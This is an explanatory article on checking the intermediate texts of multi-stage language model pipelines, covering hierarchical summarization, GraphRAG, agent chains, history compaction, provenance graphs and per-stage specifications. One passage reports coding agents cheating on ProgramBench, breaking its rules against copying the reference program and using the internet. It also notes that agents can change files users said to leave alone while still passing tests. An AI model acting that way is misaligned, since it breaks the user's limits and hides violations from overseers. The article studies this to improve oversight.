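# Checking the Intermediate Outputs of Multi-Stage Language Model Pipelines

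## What a multi-stage pipeline produces before its final output

A multi-stage language model pipeline is a program that calls a language model several times and uses text from earlier calls in later ones. In each call, the model takes a text, called the prompt, and generates a continuation. The prompt usually contains an instruction and the material to work on. One prompt might extract the figures from a company's filings, and another might turn those figures into a report. The person who asked for the report normally receives only the report. Many writing tools similarly use one call to draft an outline and further calls to fill in its sections.

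Each step of such a program is a stage. A stage is usually one kind of model call with its own prompt, though the program may repeat that call hundreds of times on different inputs. The source is the material that enters from outside, and the final output is the text that goes to the reader. An intermediate output is any text that one stage produces and a later stage uses. An interface is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. In code, an interface is often a single line that pastes one text into the next prompt. Unless the program adds labels, nothing in that prompt distinguishes a source sentence from a model's paraphrase of it.

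The most common reason for working in stages is the length of the input. A model accepts a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Some models now have windows of a million tokens, which has made some pipelines unnecessary, but a model can still handle a text poorly even when it fits. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy drops well before the input fills its 272,000-token window when the answer depends on nearly every line. Large windows can also shorten a pipeline without removing its intermediate outputs. *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns one model-driven agent to each document and includes a procedure for merging the agents' findings in repeated rounds. Each merge had room for 750,000 tokens, so all the findings in the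 paper's tests fitted into one round, but the merging call still worked from the agents' findings without receiving the documents themselves.

### Hierarchical merging step by step

Suppose a program has to summarize a 120,000-token public inquiry report in a page or two. It first cuts the report into 15 chunks of 8,000 tokens, then calls the model once per chunk with the same instruction and stores the 15 summaries. If each summary is a fifth as long as its chunk, five of them together are 8,000 tokens long, so the program can join the summaries of chunks 1 to 5 and ask the model for one summary of the joined text. It does the same for the summaries of chunks 6 to 10 and 11 to 15. A last call turns the three second-level summaries into the final summary.

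That makes 19 calls and 19 texts, of which 18 are intermediate outputs. Only the first 15 calls receive any of the inquiry's own words, because the four merging calls receive only summaries.

Hierarchical merging summarizes the chunks of a document, then summarizes groups of those summaries until one is left. It is the best-known case of recursive prompting, in which a program applies a model to the model's own earlier outputs, level by level, until a single text remains. Two merging levels may share a prompt, but they count as separate stages for checking because their inputs are a different number of summarization steps away from the source.

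The numbers in the example are close to those of real experiments. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) summarized US court documents averaging about 156,000 tokens and recent books averaging about 133,000, with chunks of 8,000 tokens and the same limit on each merge. Smaller chunks mean more texts. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) used chunks of 2,048 tokens for 22 books averaging 118,000 tokens and reported an average of about 71 texts per book.

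### A method meant to help people judge

Hierarchical merging with language models goes back to *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), in which a team at OpenAI used GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the books in the training set averaged over 100,000 words. If a text was short enough, the model summarized it directly. Otherwise, the team cut it into pieces, and the model summarized each piece by the same rule and then summarized the combined summaries. The summaries form a tree, with passages of the book at the bottom and one summary at the top, and each step shortens its input by a factor of five to ten. Because a passage from late in a novel makes little sense alone, each call also received as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit.

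Wu and colleagues split the task partly because of the books' length and partly because they trained the model on human judgments. Nobody can judge the summary of a novel without having read the novel, and collecting judgments that way would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point. This is an example of the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to give a model a useful training signal on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate. Splitting the task let a labeler (a person paid to write or rank summaries) compare a summary with a short passage, or a merged summary with the few summaries beneath it, without reading the rest of the book. Wu and colleagues expected the tree to be useful to readers as well. Someone who doubts a fact in the final summary can trace it down through the levels to the original passage. That path, from a final claim back through the intermediate outputs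 to its source passages, is the claim's provenance.

Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, not against the part of the book it was supposed to represent. A merged summary that repeated a mistake from the level below could therefore earn a good mark. Mistakes did accumulate across steps, and when Wu and colleagues tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020, whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than summaries from any of the separate steps. Slightly more than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average the model scored well below human writers.

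In one example from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand, and the chapter as a whole makes it clear that he wants a dance. The passage given to the model did not contain that context, and the summary turned the request into a proposal of marriage. Randomly moving the points where the program cut the text also produced noticeably different summaries of the same book.

The method later stopped requiring training. *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses an off-the-shelf model with three prompts, one to summarize a chunk, one to merge summaries, and one to merge them with earlier merged summaries as context. LangChain, a widely used programming library, includes a ready-made version. Relying on prompts alone made the method easy to adopt, but it also removed the labelers, who read intermediate summaries in the original project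 because the training depended on it. A pipeline of prompts runs to the end whether or not anyone reads its intermediate summaries.

Hierarchical merging is still used, for example in *BookAsSumQA* (2025), which applies it to book-length text alongside its usual alternative, incremental updating. In incremental updating, the model keeps one running summary, revises it after each chunk and compresses it when it grows too long, so every version except the last is an intermediate output. Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify unsupported content, and they address this by giving the merging calls selected source passages again.

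### Other pipelines with the same structure

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that answers questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are. A model processes the documents in chunks and lists the people, organizations and other entities in each, with their relationships and a short description of every item. The program joins these into a graph, and a clustering algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities. The model then summarizes each community, using the summaries of smaller communities for larger ones when the full material does not fit. When a question arrives, the model drafts partial answers from batches of community summaries and scores each draft for helpfulness. A last call combines the best drafts into the final answer.

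Metropolitansky and Larson ran GraphRAG on 1,479 news articles and counted about 114,000 texts behind each answer, including about 3,200 chunks of the articles and more than 95,000 extracted entities and relationships. The pipeline produced all but about 80 of these texts before receiving any questions and reused them for all 20 questions, so a wrong description in the reused texts can affect several answers.

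Another form is a chain of agents, each a model prompted to do a particular job. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) imitated a software company in which a product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, a project manager distributes the tasks, engineers write the code and a quality engineer writes the tests. They compared free conversation between agents to the telephone game and made the agents hand over documents in fixed formats. The agents put these documents in a shared pool, where later agents can look up the original requirements.

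Other chains have no such pool. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a financial analysis chain in which a Researcher extracts figures, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer produces the narrative and a Reviewer checks it. Each agent receives only its predecessor's text, so the Reviewer can notice that two sentences contradict each other but has no company filing to compare them with.

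In both forms a programmer fixes the stages in advance, whereas a recursive language model determines them during the run. Zhang and colleagues store the long input as a variable in a Python session and at first give the model only facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code that inspects parts of the input, cuts it into slices and calls a model on as many slices as needed. The code stores the results in further variables until one holds the answer. A depth setting limits how deeply calls can be nested. At depth 1 the called models only answer, and at greater depths they can write code and make further calls.

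The benefit of the extra levels is less clear. On OOLONG, a benchmark whose questions require nearly all of a 131,000-token input, Zhang and colleagues report 44.0 for GPT-5 alone and 56.0 for the recursive version at depth 1. A reproduction with other models, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), had mixed results on the same benchmark. DeepSeek v3.2's score rose from 0 without recursion to 42.1 at depth 1, then fell to 33.7 at depth 2. Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6 without recursion to 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2.

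Later work made the idea more formal. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines special markers for a call and a return. A call opens a fresh context for a subproblem, and only the context at the top of the stack is active. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same scheme, in which the parent computation gets back only the answer. In these designs, a checker (the person, program or model that judges an output) cannot list the intermediate outputs before the run. The design of Zhang and colleagues has one advantage over hierarchical merging. The source stays in its variable, so the top-level model can go back to it, but it may not.

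### Steps that copy and steps that rewrite

Metropolitansky and Larson define a non-generative step as one whose output consists only of unmodified pieces of its input, so it cannot misstate anything. Examples are cutting a report into chunks and running a search that returns passages word for word. A generative step may alter the text or add to it, and nearly every call to a language model is generative. A system that retrieves passages and then asks a model to answer from them has two steps, but only the second is generative, so there is no model-written text between the source and the answer.

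Extraction can involve writing new text, although the word suggests copying. In GraphRAG, the model writes the descriptions of entities and relationships itself, and Edge and colleagues class this as a form of summarization whose results may not be explicit in the source text. Steps that only copy can also cause errors. A search can miss the decisive passage, and in the *Pride and Prejudice* case the program copied every word correctly but left out the context that gave the words their meaning.

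### Claims, support and coverage

Text from a generative step is easier to check when it is divided into claims, which are statements that a checker can judge without the surrounding text. "It rejected the repair" becomes a claim when "it" is replaced with "the board", because the checker can then tell who rejected the repair.

A reference text supports a claim if it strongly implies every part of the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson describe the standard as what a careful reader would naturally infer without assumptions or outside knowledge. If a summary states that a company bought two startups as part of an expansion into healthcare, and the source mentions the purchases but gives no reason for them, the claim is not fully supported. Nor is a claim fully supported if the source contradicts it, only hints at it or does not mention it. If the source is ambiguous or contradicts itself, the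 verdict is inconclusive.

Whether a claim is supported always depends on which text it is checked against. According to chunk 7 of the inquiry report, the board deferred a repair, but according to the summary of that chunk, the board rejected it. The second-level summary for chunks 6 to 10 repeats the word "rejected", and so does the final summary. The claim "The board rejected the repair" therefore has full support in the second-level summary and in the summary of chunk 7, but none in chunk 7 itself.

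Coverage, by contrast, is the share of important facts in a stage's input that also appear in its output. Chunk 3 of the inquiry report records that three inspectors dissented from the findings, but the summary of chunk 3 omits this. No later call can restore the dissent, because the merging stages never receive chunk 3. Checking each claim in the final summary will not reveal the omission, because there is no claim about the dissent to check. The checker has to start from the input and identify which facts the output should include.

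| Texts | Number | The repair | The inspectors' dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of the report | 15 | Deferred (chunk 7) | Present (chunk 3) |
| Chunk summaries | 15 | Rejected (summary 7) | Absent |
| Second-level summaries | 3 | Rejected (chunks 6 to 10) | Absent |
| Final summary | 1 | Rejected | Absent |

Researchers who compare whole summaries use a similar pair of measures. One metric in Ou and Lapata's experiments combines fact precision, the share of a summary's facts that a reference text implies, with fact recall, the share of the reference's facts that the summary implies. Their reference is an expert's summary of the same document, so it already reflects a judgment about what matters. An intermediate output rarely comes with such a reference, so the checker must decide which facts in the input are important before measuring coverage. Even a summary with high coverage can omit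 a crucial fact. If a checker lists 20 important facts in chunk 3 and the summary leaves out only the dissent, coverage is still 95 percent.

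## Why intermediate outputs go unchecked, and what that hides

The reader of the inquiry summary sees one of the pipeline's 19 texts. The person running the pipeline could open the other 18 but has several practical reasons not to.

There is usually too much to read. Checking the 15 chunk summaries also means reading the chunks, which together make up the 120,000-token report that the pipeline was supposed to save someone from reading. In larger systems, such as the GraphRAG run that had over 100,000 texts behind each answer, no person could check the outputs.

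Many pipelines also never save their intermediate outputs. Each one is a variable in a program and disappears when the program ends unless a programmer has written code to save it. At least one research dataset has the final texts of a staged process without the intermediate ones. A partial archive may not help. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that if the stored copy is itself a summary, the loss is permanent. Sometimes the instructions are missing too. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) compares 29 prompts that tell a model how to summarize an agent's past work, but it leaves out Claude Code and the built-in summarizing services of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose prompts are not public. Without a stage's instructions, a checker cannot tell whether the stage followed them.

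Benchmarks give developers little reason to check intermediate outputs. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on PaperBench, which grades a code repository meant to reproduce a research paper, and on ProgramBench, which counts how many tests a rebuilt program passes. Neither score covers the summaries that the agents write for themselves while working.

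Intermediate outputs also lack reference answers. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) used 150 Wikipedia plot summaries of novels to evaluate summaries by models, but nobody has written a reference summary of the seventh 8,000-token chunk of each novel. Even summaries of whole texts are hard to score objectively, so *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2024) analyzes only the cost of hierarchical merging and incremental updating. A checker can compare each intermediate output with its input instead of a reference, but this takes longer than running an automatic score.

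Checking is also expensive. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had three people rate every summary in their sample, and they say annotation costs limited its size. Using models as checkers is cheaper, but the better models cost more. Hicke and colleagues needed a model to match summary sentences to chapters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missed matches, but they chose a model that scored 80 because it was much cheaper to run on thousands of summaries.

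Finally, the texts look finished even when they are inaccurate. On a five-point scale, raters in Liu and colleagues' study scored human-written summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of five recent models for informativeness and faithfulness, but they found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent than the human ones. Coherent prose is therefore weak evidence that a summary is accurate. The next stage doesn't guard against errors either, because its prompt normally presents the text as material to work from. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes how an agent's later reasoning builds on a faulty summary without correcting it.

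### Readable chains and checked chains

Developers sometimes call staged pipelines transparent because a person can open every intermediate text. But on a given run, nobody may have opened the texts and compared them with their inputs, so an evaluation should report separately whether anyone did.

The best-known user study of such pipelines concerns the software property. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) built an interface that shows each step of a chain of model calls and lets the user edit the text between steps. They compared it with Sandbox, a single text box, using the same 137-billion-parameter model, LaMDA, in both. Each of the 20 participants, all from a large software company, did one task in both interfaces, with the order varied between participants. They either rewrote blunt feedback on a presentation as a friendly review with suggestions or made English-French flashcards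 for a trip to Paris.

Participants rated the interfaces from 1 to 7. For control, the chain scored 6.2 and Sandbox 4.5. For helping them think through the task, the chain scored 6.0 and Sandbox 3.6. Their agreement with the statement "The system is transparent about how it arrives at its final result" averaged 5.4 for the chain, significantly higher than for Sandbox. Two raters who did not know which interface produced each result preferred the chain's result in 85 and 80 percent of the pairs.

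The participants did work with the intermediate texts. In the chain, 77 percent of their edits to prompts and outputs refined existing model text, compared with 41 percent in Sandbox. Some participants deleted flashcard topics unrelated to travel before the next step could use them, which Wu, Terry and Cai compare to unit testing, where programmers test each part of a program separately. But the study measured perceived transparency and control, along with the quality of the results. It did not test whether people detect errors in intermediate texts, and an irrelevant flashcard topic is much easier to notice than a "deferred" that has become "rejected". The participants also had up to 25 minutes to work on a short chain, a very different situation from running a pipeline with hundreds of calls.

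### What an end check can establish

Checking the final output against the source can find claims that the source does not support. For example, a checker who looks up the repair in chunk 7 of the inquiry report will see that the board deferred it, so the final summary is wrong. This check works for any number of stages and requires no saved intermediate outputs. It may be enough for a reader deciding whether to rely on one sentence.

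The end check cannot show where the error arose. Suppose the summary of chunk 7 had correctly included the word "deferred", and the call that merged the summaries of chunks 6 to 10 had changed it. The final summary would be identical, but the developer would have to fix the merging prompt instead of the chunk prompt. Repeating the end check on a thousand documents would give a good estimate of the pipeline's overall error rate but would not distinguish the two cases.

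Passing the check also doesn't show how a claim reached the final summary. If chunks 2 and 11 both give the cost of the repair, either one supports a final claim about the cost, and the check doesn't show which chunk's summary passed on the figure. The claim may not have come from the source at all. Hicke and colleagues asked nine models to summarize novels, sometimes with the full text and sometimes with only the title and author. On a 100-point measure of word overlap with the Wikipedia summary, the full-text summaries averaged 4.19 and the title-only summaries 3.62, while human summaries of different novels averaged 1.23 against each other. Shared character names probably explain part of this, but the models could evidently write something relevant about these books without the text. A correct statement in a summary of a famous novel is therefore weak evidence that information from the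 relevant chapter made it through the pipeline.

All this assumes that the checker has the source, which the Reviewer in the financial chain described earlier did not have. Whether correcting errors earlier produces a better final text is a separate question, and answering it requires experiments that compare gates with an end check.

### Agents that summarize their own history

An agent works on a task over many model calls, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor, and each call normally receives the history of the work so far. When the history nears the context window's limit, the program asks a model to summarize it, discards the original and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the agents that do this, and notes that each new summary builds on the previous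 one. Compaction is therefore incremental updating applied to the agent's own work.

Some loss is unavoidable, as *KVMem* (2026) explains. Two histories can differ in one detail and still have the same summary. If a later step depends on that detail, the model cannot reliably act correctly in both cases, because it receives the same text. The model has to write the summary before anyone knows which details will matter. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), specific numbers and exceptions to general rules are among the first details lost. Summaries can also add material, and *Prune the Summary, Not the History* reports about four unsupported pieces of reasoning per summary in its training data.

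In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how summarizing an agent's history affects its later work. They took 200 search, programming and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and interrupted each one a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of 12 models then summarized the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary, limited to as many further actions as the successful attempt had needed. The agent completed 56.7 percent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 percent with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5. The action limit may account for part of the drop, since a continuation can need more steps than the original successful attempt.

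In search tasks, average success fell from 52.9 percent after an early interruption to 34.6 percent after a late one, while in programming it rose from 64.0 to 86.1 percent. A programming agent's progress remains in its files, but a search agent's findings exist only in the history. Among the failures, Chen and colleagues found that agents repeated finished work more often when the summary had omitted something critical. Other summaries presented tentative evidence as settled, which was more common when the agent stopped too early than when it ran out of actions.

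*You don't need long context* (2026) accepts that compaction loses information but argues that long tasks do not require the whole history in context, because an agent could look up older parts when it needs them. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) gives some support for keeping originals available. In its tests of memory for long conversations, stored verbatim passages worked better than facts extracted by a model. But when Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, no model did measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A person could still use the saved file to check the summary.

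### If only the final output matters

A user might reasonably object that none of this matters if the final output is good. Salle and colleagues have the best evidence for this view. They made agents summarize their histories whenever these reached a set length, which they varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models summarized 15 to 28 times per run on average. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored clearly worse, on PaperBench.

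The same experiments show losses that the scores did not reflect. ProgramBench's instructions contain three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the reference program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although the prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Models differed widely: Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73.

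The lost rules did not explain when agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first summary. The experiment therefore shows a loss that the score could not detect, but not that the loss did harm. Salle and colleagues found similar losses in 44 real programming sessions, where they used a model to identify 269 user instructions and check whether the next summary kept them. The summaries dropped 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. Tests can miss violations of these instructions, since a program can pass every test even after the agent has changed a file that the user told it not to touch.

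So the objection holds only to the extent that the end check covers what the user cares about. For software, a good set of tests can cover much of that. A summary is harder for its reader to check, because noticing that the inspectors' dissent is missing requires already knowing what the report says, which the reader wanted to learn from the summary.

### If the whole document fits in one call

If a single call takes the whole document and returns the summary, there are no intermediate outputs, and any unsupported claim must have come from that call. A single call is the better design when it works as well as a staged pipeline.

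Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to think about when it does. They express the score of a chunked pipeline, as a share of the ideal score, as a product of three factors:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model)

The task factor is the share of the ideal score achievable with perfect partial results from every chunk and the best possible merging. The aggregator factor is the share of that score the actual merging call keeps when given perfect partial results, and the model factor accounts for errors in the actual partial results. With factors of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the pipeline keeps about 77 percent of the ideal score. The task factor depends heavily on what each chunk's call must return. For example, to find the second-smallest number in a long list, each call must return its chunk's two smallest numbers. If it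 returns only the second-smallest, even perfect merging can miss the answer.

A single call avoids these losses but becomes less accurate as the input grows. Xu and colleagues prove that if the single call's error grows faster than linearly with input length, while the error per chunk stays bounded, chunking must be more accurate beyond some length, though the proof does not give that length. In their experiments, which included summarization, weaker models working on chunks often beat a stronger model in a single call. Those models dated from 2024, and newer ones may handle most documents better in a single call.

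More recent evidence favors the single call, though it comes from question answering. *ChunkRank* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 either whole documents or 256-token pieces. The results were about equal when one passage contained the answer, but when the answer required combining passages, the single call got 55.1 percent right and the chunked version 34.6 percent. Pieces that small separate related evidence far more often than 8,000-token chunks would.

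There is less evidence on summarization. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) found that chunking helped some older models, such as Llama 2 70B, and made little difference to others or slightly hurt them. Hicke and colleagues tested single calls to models with context windows of more than 500,000 tokens, and found that the summaries gave more weight to the ends of novels than human summaries did. Their study had no staged condition, so it cannot show whether chunking would have distributed attention better. No published study seems to compare single-call and staged summarization directly with 2026 models, so anyone choosing between them has to test both on their own documents.

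Larger context windows make agents summarize their histories less often. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the GPT models and Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 0.7 to 2 times per run at the 380,000-token threshold. But stages are still necessary for collections that exceed every window and for the many models that organizations run on their own hardware. Some of these models accept 32,000 tokens or fewer, according to *ChunkRank*.

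## Recording a run and stating what each stage must deliver

Checking the summary of chunk 7 requires the summary, the chunk, and a way to know that the program made the summary from that chunk. A folder of saved texts doesn't establish that connection. Metropolitansky and Larson record it by describing a run (one execution of a pipeline) as a directed acyclic graph.

### A run as a graph of texts

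Each node in the graph is a text, either a piece of the source, an intermediate output or the final output. An edge from text u to text v means the program used u as an input when it produced v. The graph is directed because every edge has a start and an end, and acyclic because following the edges never leads back to an earlier text. Pieces of the source have no incoming edges, and the final output has no outgoing ones.

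In the graph for the inquiry report, C1 to C15 are the chunks, S1 to S15 their summaries, M1 to M3 the second-level summaries and F the final summary. Each chunk has an edge to its summary. Each of S1 to S5 has an edge to M1, each of S6 to S10 to M2, and each of S11 to S15 to M3. M1, M2 and M3 each have an edge to F. The graph has 34 nodes and 33 edges. The history of the repair passes from C7 through S7 and M2 to F, while the inspectors' dissent appears in C3 but does not reach S3.

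Developers often draw pipelines with one node per step, so a call that summarizes five chunks gets one node. Metropolitansky and Larson's graph has six nodes for the same call, one for each chunk and one for the summary. When the summary contains a mistake, the checker has to compare it with particular chunks, which the separate nodes identify.

Edges between steps can also mislead. In LangGraph, a tool for building such pipelines, an edge means that one step ran after another, whether or not the later step used the earlier one's output. Suppose a bug in the inquiry pipeline dropped S7 from the prompt that produced M2. A graph of steps would look normal, because the merging call still ran after the summarizing calls. A graph of texts, built from the prompts the program actually sent, would lack the edge from S7 to M2.

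The edges must include texts that a call received only as context. If the inquiry pipeline gave each call the preceding summaries, as OpenAI's book project did, S7 would have incoming edges from C7 and from each of S1 through S6. A claim in S7 that C7 doesn't support might then come from S4, but a checker who knew only about C7 would conclude that the model had invented it. In incremental updating, each version of the running summary needs its own node.

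Each node also has a stage number, which can stay the same or rise along an edge but never fall. In GraphRAG, the kind of text determines the number, from the chunks in stage 1 to the final answer in stage 6. Stage 3 contains the combined descriptions of items found in several chunks. An entity found in only one chunk has no combined description, so its edge runs directly from its description in stage 2 to a community summary in stage 4. Hierarchical merging has no single correct numbering, but counting levels up from the chunks works well. Numbered this way, all 22 of Metropolitansky and Larson's book graphs had four stages. Each graph had between 29 and 148 nodes, including 2 to 6 second-level summaries, few enough for one person to read.

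### What to store for each text

The graph needs an entry for every text, and each entry should contain enough detail for someone else to judge the text later.

| What to store | Entry for the summary of chunk 7 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label and stage | S7, stage 2 | Other entries can refer to it |
| Text | The summary exactly as the merging call received it | Code between stages may trim or reformat a text |
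| Inputs | C7 | These form the edges of the graph |
| Prompt | The full prompt and the version of the instruction | A checker can see whether the instruction and all the input arrived |
| Model version | The exact version name | Providers change the model behind a general name |
| Settings | Randomness setting and output limit | A low limit can cut a summary short |
| Retries | Two attempts, the first cut off at the limit | Frequent retries point to an unreliable stage |
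| Discarded drafts | The first attempt and the reason for discarding it | A discarded draft may be better than its replacement |
| Sentence numbers | S7.1 to S7.60 | A checker can cite the exact sentence |

A discarded draft has no outgoing edges, so without a label it could be mistaken for a final output. If the program pastes the draft into the next attempt's prompt, the draft becomes an input and needs an edge to that attempt.

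Sentence numbers are most useful when the program assigns them and a model does the checking. Metropolitansky and Larson have the model return the numbers of relevant sentences, and their program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model cannot invent one, though it can still choose an irrelevant one. Their method for tracing errors relies on these numbers.

The record should also list the planned calls, because a missing output is easy to overlook. For *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) planned 720 calls and kept a ledger of them. Seven calls failed with address or timeout errors and left no saved output, and the ledger showed that they were missing. Outsiders can recalculate the results from the published materials, but they cannot judge the outputs because those materials leave out the raw prompts and responses.

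Storage is rarely an obstacle for a pipeline of this size. The inquiry run's 34 texts total about 150,000 tokens and take up well under a megabyte. Confidentiality can be a bigger problem, since the record copies passages from the source into more places and may need the same access rules as the source.

Rerunning a pipeline later is a poor substitute for recording the original run. Metropolitansky and Larson wanted to reuse book summaries that readers had already checked for errors, but the original project had not kept all the intermediate outputs. They had to regenerate the higher-level summaries, which produced new final summaries with new claims. Only 48 percent of the 734 claims restated something the readers had already found accurate, so the researchers had to check the rest by hand.

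### Requirements for each kind of output

With a complete record, a checker can see what each stage produced. To judge that output, the checker also needs a specification, a short statement of what the stage should have produced. For the inquiry report, three kinds of output need a specification.

| Requirement | Chunk summaries (S1 to S15) | Second-level summaries (M1 to M3) | Final summary (F) |
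|---|---|---|---|
| Format | At most 1,600 tokens, with a line on dissents even if there are none | At most 1,600 tokens, with the same line on dissents | One or two pages of prose |
| Support | The chunk supports every claim | The five summaries and their chunks support every claim | The inquiry report supports every claim |
| Coverage | All findings, decisions, recommendations and dissents | All findings, major decisions, recommendations and dissents | Main findings, all recommendations and any dissent |
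| Relations between facts | Who decided what, and when | Order of events across chunks, and any contradictions between chunks | Each dissent stays with the finding it disputes |
| Needs of the next stage or reader | Full names, dates and page numbers | Page numbers, and one name for each person or body | Page numbers for looking up the report |

The last row is easiest to fill in from right to left. If the final summary must give page numbers, the second-level summaries must contain them, and so must the chunk summaries. Likewise, "last March" makes sense to someone reading chunk 7, but nothing in a merging call's input shows which year it means.

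The support row lists the texts to compare. M2 can agree fully with S7 and still be wrong about the repair, so its specification also requires support from the chunks. The specification has to define what the checker compares and which facts count as important. How to score support and coverage is a separate question.

Relations need their own row because a summary can contain all the right facts and connect them wrongly. Suppose the board deferred the repair in March (chunk 7) and engineers first reported corrosion in June (chunk 9). "The board deferred the repair despite reports of corrosion" includes both events but reverses their order, which implies that the board ignored a warning it had not yet received.

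The same five requirements work for other pipelines, though the details differ. If one call writes an outline and later calls write an article from it, the outline could have these requirements:

- **Format:** each entry has a heading, a one-sentence point and the labels of its sources.
- **Support:** the listed sources support the point.
- **Coverage:** every topic in the assignment has an entry.
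- **Relations:** an entry that depends on an earlier argument names it.
- **Next stage:** each entry lists the terms and facts that earlier sections will already have explained, because the call that writes section 4 may receive only the entry for section 4.

For a table of figures extracted from company filings and used in a report, the requirements could be:

- **Format:** each row has a company, period, item, value, unit, currency and page number.
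- **Support:** the value appears on that page with that meaning.
- **Coverage:** every requested item has a row, with "not reported" where the filing gives no figure.
- **Relations:** each value stays with its own period and company, and restated figures remain distinct from the originals.
- **Next stage:** figures for comparison use the same unit and currency, because a later call that calculates growth may not notice that one is in thousands and the other in millions.

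### Why valid format proves little

Format is the easiest requirement to check automatically, so it is often the only one a program checks. Many pipelines pass data between stages as JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields. A schema lists the fields and the type of value each should contain, and ordinary code can test whether an output follows it.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how many errors such a test misses. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared each value in the output with the correct one. On 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.9 percent of the time, but only 82.5 percent of its values were correct, and fewer than half of its outputs had every value correct. The best model got 83.0 percent of the values right. On meeting transcripts, the best score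 was 23.7 percent. In one meeting, the target age for a product was 15 to 35, but a model entered 25 to 35, an error that no format test would catch.

These scores somewhat exaggerate the problem. An answer of "United States" counted as wrong if the reference was "American". With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 88.7 percent on the Wikipedia questions. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning where possible, so current models may do better in normal use. Enforcing the schema while the model writes does not solve the problem. In a test of three models on the meeting transcripts, it changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

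Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that used a single model call to turn each industrial shift's logs into a JSON summary for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which specified the sections and contents required for these three uses. Some required sections lacked fields and others contained empty lists, so a crew could not tell whether the shift had been quiet or the model had left something out.

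The engineers then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value already existed in the log. More than half of the fields, including timestamps and severity ratings, had values that did. In the new design, ordinary code copies these values. The model only assigns each log entry to a section and classifies it, and every answer includes the entry's identifier. Code then merges the answers with the copied values. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the source value and records the conflict. A final model call links the conclusions to log entries, but Microsoft calls this the least validated part.

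On 15 synthetic logs, the first version of this design met the contract 47 percent of the time. In every failing log, the operator had recorded no system conditions. The engineers changed the program to record what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and compliance rose to 73 percent and then to 100 percent. But code now fills every required section, so the score could stay at 100 percent even if the model misclassified every entry. The engineers also developed the fixes on the same synthetic logs and did not test the system on real ones.

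It is also useful for summaries to state explicitly that nothing was found, which is why the inquiry specification requires a line on dissents. The summary of chunk 3 must then either mention the three inspectors or falsely state that nobody dissented. A checker can compare that false statement with chunk 3, but would have no statement to compare if the summary simply left the dissents out.

### When the evidence gets worse and the format improves

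Rahman tested how poor evidence affects the format and content of a stage's output. He uses the term Evidence-State Reliability for whether the evidence reaching a stage is complete, grounded in the source, consistent and usable enough for that stage's task. The experiment used 60 cases based on a US database of consumer finance complaints, each in four versions: a clean baseline, a condensed version that lost details, one that lacked required elements, and one with conflicting information. The model GLM-5.2 processed each version in three stages. The first made a decision, the second audited the evidence and the decision, and the third, called escalation, was meant to recover from any problems.

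An output counted as successful if its format was valid and the model had also given a positive judgment of validity in it.

| Evidence | Valid format: decision / audit / escalation | Success: decision / audit / escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% / 52% / 42% | 51% / 52% / 42% |
| Condensed | 85% / 80% / 72% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
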